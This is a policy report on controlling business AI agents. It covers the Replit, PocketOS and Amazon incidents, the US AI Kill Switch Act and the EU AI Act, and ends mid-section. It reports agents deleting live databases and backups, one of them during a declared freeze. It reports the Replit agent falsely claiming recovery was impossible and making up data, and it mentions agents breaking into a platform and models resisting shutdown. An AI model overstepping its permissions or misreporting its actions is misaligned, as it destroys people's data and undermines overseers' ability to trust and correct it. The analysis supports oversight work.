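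The comparison with METR is loose, as Anthropic acknowledges. The five-hour figure is the time a person would need for the task, and a model may finish it much faster. A 50% success rate is also too low to justify leaving an agent alone with a live database. Most importantly, the overhang compares an agent's autonomy with its ability, whereas the gap in this field is between its autonomy and people's control over it. A developer can give an agent less autonomy than it could handle and still not notice when it deletes the wrong files.

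Anthropic concludes from its data that governments should not require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. This advice serves Anthropic's business, since its customers get more done without interruptions. The testers' results still support it, because requiring approvals like theirs would not have stopped most of the dangerous commands.

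### From code to prices and refunds

Programmers have unusually good ways to recover from an agent's mistakes. They can test the code, compare it with the previous version and restore that version before a mistake affects any customer, but a wrong price or refund usually reaches customers at once. Anthropic expects trust in agents to grow more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

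A developer usually watches one agent carry out a task that the developer chose, and knows what the result should look like. An employee approving refunds sees hundreds of unrelated claims from strangers, which makes it much harder to interrupt at the right moment. The more hopeful reading of Anthropic's data therefore applies poorly to that job.

The decline in attention probably carries over well to refund requests, because it depends on a long run of requests that are nearly all fine. But a screen can show the amount, the order and the rule in terms any employee understands, which might keep the catch rate closer to that of Yan's participants. An automated reviewer would need new testing for refunds, since recognising a destructive command is no evidence that it can tell whether a customer is owed $60.

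According to Anthropic, Adobe's merchandising team uses Claude Code in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. The agent works without interruption, and engineers review the finished changes instead of approving each command. A retailer could handle a weekly price list the same way, but this review would be too slow for refunds that customers expect within minutes.

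### Why users switched the control off

Claude Code had an approval step by default before Anthropic introduced auto mode, but users turned it off. Each request took a few seconds and broke their concentration, the harm it might prevent was rare, and one setting stopped the requests. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether. Auto mode's automated review gave these users a control where they had had almost none, but it replaced the judgement of the minority who had reviewed requests carefully. A company can enforce a limit for both groups with what Anthropic calls deny rules, which block an action in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all requests.

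## Stopping an agent in production: Replit, PocketOS, Amazon and the US shutdown bill

An agent can do its damage before anyone can stop it. Coding agents deleted the live databases of two businesses, one in July 2025 and one in April 2026, and people could only respond afterwards. Amazon's outages between December 2025 and March 2026 lasted hours, which left time to intervene, but Amazon disputes press reports that AI tools caused them. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed a law on shutting down AI systems. It targets catastrophes involving the largest developers' models and would do little to help a company that needs to stop its own agent.

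### Replit: a freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform that hosts the app's database and provides an AI agent to write the software. He then declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the app's live database of business contacts. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Replit's chief executive responded publicly. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) treats them as his claims.

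In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin dated the deletion to the day before. According to Tom's Hardware, he discovered it himself and then questioned the agent about it. The data was already deleted by the time he noticed, so a stop button could not have saved it.

Lemkin didn't know the data was recoverable. According to SFist (2025), he said the agent had invented reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that also covered database changes, though it would discard any other work done since. Replit recovered the data, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent's false claim could have made the loss worse if Lemkin had started rebuilding the database by hand.

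The agent also said it had "panicked", which many headlines repeated. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model produced it in the same way as its false claim about recovery. A log kept by the database would at least have recorded which command ran and when.

Lemkin's freeze failed because it was only an instruction in a chat. If Replit's software had removed the agent's permission to change the live database when he declared the freeze, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent decided. Geeks Around Globe reports that Replit afterwards separated databases and made rollback safer. With separate databases, an agent can damage the development copy without affecting the one customers use.

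### PocketOS: nine seconds and thirty hours

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. In April 2026, it was using the coding tool Cursor, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, directly on its live systems. During a routine task, the agent erased the live database with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

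Railway's system also erased the backups, along with months of consumer data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, which relies on a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted the rental firms, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). An AI model wrote the OECD summary, so the 30-hour figure is less certain than the deletion.

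Crane blamed "systemic failures" by the AI and cloud companies. He had an interest in blaming them, since PocketOS had let the agent work with access to its live systems. But he may be partly right, because Cursor could have prevented the loss by holding the deletion for approval, and Railway could have prevented it by keeping the backups where the same request would not erase them. PocketOS could also have prevented it by confining the agent to a test copy.

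The rental firms could do none of this, because they had not deployed the agent and may not have known that PocketOS used one. A firm that kept its bookings only in PocketOS's software would have had no list of customers due to collect a car that morning. A printed or downloaded copy of the next few days' bookings would have been a crude but effective backup.

### Amazon's disputed outages

The reports on Amazon are about its cloud business, AWS, in December and its shopping site in March. They rely heavily on internal documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon disputes several of their claims.

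| | December 2025 | 2 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | An AWS tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region | Delivery times at checkout were wrong | Customers could not check out or see prices and account details |
| Reported extent | 13 hours | 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | Six hours and 6.3 million lost orders |
| Reported cause | The coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment | Amazon's AI assistant Q, in part | A change made without the formal approval process |

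The Financial Times reported the December outage. According to The Standard's summary, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same problem could have occurred with any tool or with manual work. It said the interruption was brief and no customers had contacted it about it, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

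Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because the access settings permitted the deletion and the agent chose it. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards, and Amazon confirms that it added this requirement for access to live systems. The two reports are consistent if the sign-off rule applied to Kiro's usual route but not to everything its operator could reach.

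The figures for lost orders in March come from NDTV, which cites Business Insider's report on internal documents. The link to AI is weaker for that month. Amazon said that only one of that week's incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that one incident, probably the one on 2 March, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. The tool's advice therefore went through a person before it affected the live system, but the engineer had no better information than the tool.

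The outage on 5 March reportedly led to about 50 times as many lost orders, and its reported cause was a missing approval rather than an AI tool. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon attributed the outage to a software deployment.

Part of the dispute is about what Amazon's managers believed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website*, cites a Financial Times report that an internal document for a meeting on 10 March first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide the link, or it may have found that the link was wrong.

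Reports of new approval rules also conflict. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this. According to NDTV, he also announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 important systems, under which two people had to review each change and engineers had to document it in an approval tool. Amazon's denial was about new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, while the reset seems to have covered all changes, so the denial could be true even if Amazon tightened approval generally.

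### When a stop comes in time

Whether a stop mechanism limits the damage depends on how fast the harm unfolds and how quickly someone can act. If harm builds up at a steady rate, the damage before the stop, or exposure, is:

*exposure = harm rate × (detection time + response time)*

In the invented shop's run of wrong refunds, at $60 a minute, suppose an alarm goes off after 20 minutes and the supervisor takes another 10 to suspend the agent:

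*$60 × (20 + 10) = $1,800*

Cutting detection time to five minutes would reduce the loss to $900. Improving the response alone could save at most $600, so the shop should work on the alarm first.

Now suppose a coding agent at the shop erases 90,000 order records in nine seconds, or 10,000 a second. With the same 30 minutes for detection and response, the formula gives 18 million records, so the shop loses all 90,000. A supervisor who reacted within a minute would save none of them. If software detected the deletion and cut off the agent after three seconds, the shop would still lose 30,000 records. A real database may also delete everything in one step, which would leave no chance to stop the deletion partway.

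For actions this fast, the shop has to reduce the possible damage in advance:

- **A limit on the action.** Software refuses any request from the agent to delete live data. Alternatively, it hides deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it, so that a person has two days to notice instead of nine seconds.
- **Narrow access.** The agent works on a test copy and has no password or key for the live database.
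- **Separate backups.** The shop keeps copies under an account that the agent cannot reach. If it makes a copy every six hours and takes 50 orders an hour, it loses at most about 300 orders.

Backups that the same request can erase, like those at PocketOS, don't protect against this kind of failure. They may still help if a disk breaks, which is perhaps why a company can have them for years without noticing the weakness.

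The formula covers only the harm before the stop, but an outage costs money until the company restores the service. A rental firm that loses $400 an hour without its booking system would lose $12,000 in a 30-hour outage, but only $1,200 if it restored the system in three hours. A company can estimate its restoration time only if it has practised restoring a backup.

Amazon's outage on 5 March lasted long enough for a faster response to matter. If the 6.3 million lost orders were spread evenly over six hours, Amazon lost about 17,500 a minute, and restoring the site an hour sooner would have saved roughly a million orders. The harm came from a change already made, not from new actions as at Knight Capital, where the router kept sending orders for 45 minutes. Engineers had to find and reverse the faulty change, which switching off a coding tool would not have done.

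### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

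1. It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or another system that incorporates one.
2. It offers that technology to others, for instance as a hosted service.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, so the thresholds could change. It would also have to require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

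Lieu's office says the bill would require the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. Under the bill's text, however, DHS would only have to consider requiring throttling (slowing the system or limiting its use), as part of a graduated set of responses that also includes disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

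After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, which the Department of Homeland Security would then verify.

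The maximum fine is $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earned $500 million a year from its models would take in about $1.4 million a day, so each day of defiance could cost it about two weeks' revenue. For the largest developers, the fine would be a much smaller share of revenue.

### Why the bill would not help a retailer stop its agent

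A retailer that uses a large developer's model for refunds would almost certainly fall outside the bill, because it doesn't earn $500 million from the model. Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith reads the bill the same way in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, saying it targets the developers of the most powerful models and the companies that first build systems on them. The bill would not require a retailer to set a review threshold, keep a log or name someone who can suspend the agent.

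The definition of loss of control is broader than the word "catastrophic" suggests. It sets no minimum level of damage, and its examples include a system that acts against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context". On a broad reading, deleting a live database during a declared freeze could qualify if the system came from a covered company. That company would have to report it and DHS would decide whether to act, but the business that lost its database would gain no new control over the agent.

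An emergency order would also come too late to stop a fast action. The Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials, and each step adds to the response time in the formula. The power makes more sense for harm that continues for days, such as repeated attacks by many copies of the same model. A covered company could use its own shutdown sooner, but the bill does not specify how quickly that shutdown must work.

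### What a provider's shutdown would do to its customers

If DHS ordered a developer to shut down the model behind the shop's refund agent, the agent would stop even though it had been working properly. The developer would have to notify users as soon as practicable after the order, so the shop might not learn of the shutdown until its agent stopped answering.

The developer would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would then have five days to decide. The order would remain in force meanwhile, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before DHS had to answer. If the shop receives 400 refund requests a day and an employee needs six minutes for each, a week without the agent adds 280 hours of work, enough to occupy five extra employees for eight hours a day, seven days a week.

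Besides falling back to fixed rules, the shop could keep a second agent ready, built on another developer's model. It would have to test that agent first, because a different model may misapply different parts of the returns policy. Payments queued in the shop's own software might still go out, since shutting down a model does not cancel them.

The bill's graduated framework includes moving dependent operations to a backup system, and DHS must weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But most shops are not critical infrastructure, and the bill does not require developers to give customers a working substitute. A narrower order against a particular account or pattern of use would spare most businesses, if the developer could identify the source of the harm.

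Bhargava reports that some companies already ask for shutdown terms in contracts with AI vendors, because they can't shut down software that runs on someone else's computers. They can still cut off the agent's access to their own payment system without the vendor's help, and a contract can't replace that. Contracts are more useful for requiring vendors to give notice when they shut a model down, and for finding out which models a supplier like PocketOS depends on.

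### Arguments over the bill and its prospects

The bill's supporters mainly argue that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models, a point Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI makes in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu adds that the government needs a clear process, since the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers with good shutdown controls will sell more, because customers will trust them with riskier work. That is plausible, but it suggests that developers have a commercial reason to build such controls without a law. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though supporting the idea is easier than accepting the consequences of a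 particular shutdown.

Bhargava expects some opponents to argue that the capability is expensive to build, particularly for existing systems that lack it. Cost seems a weak objection for companies that earn at least $500 million from their models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises two deeper doubts. The law would still depend on the cooperation of private companies, and future models might be able to get around a kill switch. Fines and inspections partly address the first doubt. The second is harder to address because the bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but does not expressly require them to test it against a model that resists shutdown. It is also hard to see how a developer could stop copies of a model that other people had already downloaded, although DHS would have to consider how developers release their models when it sets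 the definitions.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the OpenAI breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers technology offered to others. Supporters could reply that an agent inside another company's systems has left the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming, one form of structured testing, slightly supports this reply because it specifies a controlled environment, but the bill still might not cover an unreleased model.

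On 26 November 2026, the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, which would be unusually fast. Eleven other AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Lieu's bill doesn't pass by the end of the session, he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where he will have more influence as chair of the House Democratic caucus.

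### Why access came before limits

Giving a coding agent the access a developer already has takes almost no work and lets it start at once. Restricting that access means building a test copy, creating narrower permissions and moving the backups, all before anyone has seen a problem. PocketOS let its agent work on live systems, and Kiro had its operator's permissions at AWS. On Replit, the customer could announce a freeze but had no software to enforce it. These companies may have found such access acceptable because developers rarely delete a live database by mistake and usually hesitate before deleting one.

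Amazon had more formal procedures than the two smaller companies, but AI tools increased its engineers' code output, which strained the review process, according to NDTV. The reported 90-day reset slowed changes to the most important systems so that review could catch up. Replit and AWS added their restrictions after a deletion showed what the agent could reach.

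## The EU AI Act: what it requires and which business agents it covers

The EU's AI Act would do more than the US shutdown bill to help a business control its own agent. It requires automatic logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system, but only for "high-risk" systems, and it places duties on both the provider and the deployer. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. An agent that sets consumers' credit limits or allocates shifts according to workers' behaviour is high-risk, while one that reprices groceries, reorders stock or grants refunds normally is not.

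The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people there use those systems' output, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

### What a high-risk system has to record

A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the legal text. The logs have to cover events that help with three tasks:

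- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Credit and scheduling agents have no such list, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider might therefore log only the time and result of each shift allocation and claim to comply, although an investigator would also need the rule behind the allocation and the manager who approved it to find a fault.

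Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control, so a company that rents an agent may have none unless its contract gives it access. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer. Disputes often last more than six months; Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada took more than a year from the chat to the ruling.

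### Oversight and the power to stop

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, from the same online edition, the oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

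- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The phrase "safe state" matters for an agent that works in several steps. If a manager stops a scheduling agent while it is publishing next week's roster, half the staff could follow the old roster and half the new one. A safe stop would presumably leave one complete roster in force.

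The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A deployer must also tell people when a system on the Act's list of uses makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

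Deployers also have to follow the provider's instructions, and these instructions can create a review threshold that isn't in the Act. Suppose the instructions for a scheduling agent require a manager to approve any cut in a worker's hours. An employer that switched on auto-approval for those cuts would probably breach Article 26, although it could choose which managers approve them.

### No sum of money, approval rate or stopping time

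For business agents, the only number in these articles is the six months for keeping logs.

| Control | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review threshold | People can disregard, override or reverse the output | Which actions need approval first, above what amount, and what share of them a person must check |
| Audit log | Automatic recording of relevant events, kept for at least six months | The fields in each entry, except for biometric identification |
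| Stop mechanism | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | How quickly it must work, and what happens to actions already taken |

Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act requires at least two people to verify the system's result before the deployer acts on it. The Act has no comparable rule for credit refusals or dismissals.

Unlike the EU's trading rules, the Act doesn't expressly require automatic limits or an immediate stop. This is partly because the same articles cover exam grading, border control and credit scoring, and no single amount or time would suit them all. So a deployer can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. If the invented company's agents were high-risk, Article 14 wouldn't settle whether the company needed all 14 reviewers or only one, and an authority could later find that one was too few. A large company that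 breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Five agents under Annex III

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. It can be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy, or its intended purpose can be listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

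| Agent | Nearest entry in Annex III | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Reprices groceries | Essential services, but food prices are not on the list | Normally no |
| Reorders stock | Critical infrastructure, but shops' supplies are not on the list | Normally no |
| Grants refunds | None | Normally no |
| Sets consumer credit limits | Assessing people's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Allocates shifts from workers' behaviour | Allocating tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits | Yes |

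Groceries fall outside the Act's entry on essential services, which covers only public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. Setting personal prices for each shopper would not change that, because profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, makes a system high-risk only if its use is already on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

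**Stock.** The entry on infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The draft guidelines exclude functions that only inform or optimise, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The product route doesn't normally apply either, because under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, software used solely for service efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

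**Refunds.** An agent that wrongly refuses a $60 refund stays outside the high-risk rules, because a refund is neither credit nor a public benefit. That would change if the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because it would then be assessing creditworthiness. At a payments company like Klarna, the high-risk rules could therefore cover the lending software but not the customer service assistant.

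**Credit limits.** An agent that sets a person's credit limit has to assess whether that person can repay, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The entry covers only natural persons, so a wholesaler's agent that sets limits for companies would fall outside it. A lender using a high-risk agent must also assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before first use. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. GDPR Article 22 may also apply if no person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

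An agent that gives the best-paid shifts to workers with the fewest late arrivals is allocating work by individual behaviour, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An employer has a better case that the high-risk rules don't apply if its agent uses only contracted hours and stated availability. But if the agent decides how many hours each person works, it could still be making decisions about the terms of employment, which are also on the list.

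The list also includes recruitment and dismissal. It would therefore cover the hiring of baristas by the agent at the lab's Stockholm café, and it would cover Luna's recommendation to let an employee go if Andon Market were in the EU. The duties apply to a whole system rather than to each of its tasks, so they would also extend to Luna's stock ordering and pricing. A company that wants to keep its stock ordering outside the rules would probably need a separate agent for managing staff.

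### When approval or a disclaimer is not enough

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. An employer is unlikely to qualify for this exemption by having a manager approve every roster its agent proposes. Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is doing more than preparatory work, and that a system that profiles people can never qualify. An agent that ranks workers by punctuality is profiling them even if a manager approves the result. ESMA similarly holds that a trader's approval does not take an algorithm outside the trading rules.

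Classification is harder for platforms on which a business can build almost any agent. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses across its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials otherwise show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a provider that advertises its platform for staff scheduling probably could not rely on a clause in its terms that excludes scheduling.

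If the provider excludes high-risk uses, a business that sets up the platform to allocate shifts based on workers' behaviour becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must itself meet the duties on logging and design for oversight. The 2026 amendment obliges the original provider to help, for instance by disclosing known failure modes and giving technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. An employer could then have to vouch for a model it can't inspect, with no right to help from the platform's provider. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms publish less about safety than other agent products, which would make vouching for the model harder.

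### What still applies to prices, orders and refunds

Outside the high-risk category, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and particularly affects chatbots and automated customer service, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules*. Article 50 makes the provider responsible for designing the system to inform people. A shop that builds its own refund agent and runs it under its own name is the provider. Cursor's support bot, which signed its emails "Sam", would probably need to identify itself as AI to customers in the EU.

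The duty covers dealings with any person, not only consumers. A stock agent that emails a supplier's sales staff would probably have to identify itself too, but one that places orders through the supplier's ordering system would not. A repricing agent that only changes the price list has nobody to notify. But if a shop uses personal data to set an online customer's price automatically, EU consumer law already requires the shop to tell the customer.

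Providers of systems that generate text, including replies to customers, must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that a label shows how content was made, not whether it is true.

Other duties apply whatever the level of risk. Companies must support the AI literacy of employees who operate their systems, though since the 2026 amendment they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Act also bans certain harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and the Commission considers these bans especially relevant to agents. The Act doesn't displace consumer protection law, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. None of these rules would require the invented shop to hold refunds above $100, keep an audit log or have a way to suspend its agent.

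### Do the duties fit agents?

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how well the Act deals with agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined responsibilities. They consider its approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, because agents working together create new risks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system may not cover agents' autonomous actions at all.

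The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* takes the opposite view on the definition, saying that the existing definitions cover agents even though agents are not a separate legal category. It calls its considerations "only preliminary". Staes-Polet, in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, likewise says that the Act puts requirements on both the underlying models and the agents built on them. The Act can cover agents even if it suits them badly. The two sides also overlap, since *Regulating AI Agents* draws on an earlier report that Oueslati and Staes-Polet wrote together.

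The Act's definition supports the Commission's reading. It describes an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers how to generate outputs "such as" predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The list is open, and an agent that cuts a customer's credit limit has made a decision that changes a record in the lender's system.

The logging duty also seems to cover agents' actions. Article 12 refers to events, and a change to a credit limit is an event that could easily reveal a risk. As critics note, the text doesn't name tool calls, approvals or the reasons for an action. The article also covers only logs that the AI system generates, so a lender could keep every log the Act requires and still have to ask its card processor whether a credit limit change took effect.

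The oversight rules fit agents less well. A person can disregard an output only if they see it before the agent acts on it. If an agent cuts a customer's credit limit and a shop then declines the card, an employee can restore the limit later but cannot undo the customer's embarrassment. The Act also requires oversight to match the system's level of autonomy. An authority could conclude from this that some actions need approval beforehand, but it does not have to.

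A stop button would help little against an agent that cut 50,000 limits in a minute. Article 14 also allows the provider to build in other safeguards, such as a maximum number of cuts per hour, and the provider's separate duty to manage risks might require one. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. These general duties are broad enough to require hard limits on an agent's actions, but each provider has to work out for itself that it needs them.

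The duty to keep people aware of over-reliance may also achieve little, judging by how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused. An employer could satisfy the wording with a training course and an on-screen warning, even if its managers approved every roster without reading it.

Gardhouse and colleagues make a related point about accuracy, which Article 15 requires. Measuring accuracy is a real problem for scheduling agents, because there is no known fairest roster to compare theirs with. The problem is much smaller for credit agents, because a lender can compare their predictions with who repaid.

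Hacker and Holweg's concern is the hardest to resolve from the Act's text. If one provider's agent scores workers' reliability and another's assigns shifts, each may work as designed while together they repeatedly give the same people the worst hours. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, and it requires the employer to monitor the systems it uses. Neither duty clearly requires a single log or stop mechanism covering all the connected agents.

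Articles 12 and 14 don't apply to most agents in retail and customer service, so the dispute over those articles makes little practical difference to these agents. A refund agent could have no logs and no stop mechanism without breaching either article. Rewriting the oversight rules to suit agents would not change that unless legislators also extended the list of uses the rules cover.

### Why the duties come after the agents

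The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before companies had agents like these. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than four weeks before that date.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
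| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, with some extra time for marking the output of existing systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. A company doesn't have to use a harmonised standard, but if it does, authorities presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. Without a standard, each provider has to work out what "effectively overseen" means and defend its answer.

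The most relevant standard for agents' audit logs is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems that was still a draft in 2025. Even after international publication, it would create the legal presumption of conformity only if the European standards organisations adopted it and the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

Guidance on the Act is still incomplete. The Commission published its guidelines on the transparency duties in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026, more than three months after those duties began to apply. It released draft guidelines on classification in May, which also discuss agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports a promise to adopt them by the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte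 says there is no formal timetable. The final version will not bind the courts. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published its own *Human oversight guideline*.

Further delay is possible, but companies would be unwise to count on it. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

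Even then, the high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once the provider has released the first unit of that type and model, so an employer could start using an older scheduling agent in 2029 without taking on the duties. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those used by private companies have no deadline.

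This exception was easier to apply to software that stayed the same for years. Andon Market's agent ran on at least three models within four months, and a new model can change how an agent treats late workers even if its tools and instructions stay the same. The amendment does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design. If a replacement doesn't count, a provider could release a scheduling agent in November 2027 and keep upgrading its model for years without having to add a log or a stop button.

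## Voluntary standards: Singapore's framework, NIST, ISO and payment rules

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't cover most agents that set prices, order stock or grant refunds. Companies can turn to voluntary standards for guidance on controlling these agents, and some of the most detailed come from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. IMDA announced its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI*. In May it released version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

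### Limits before supervision

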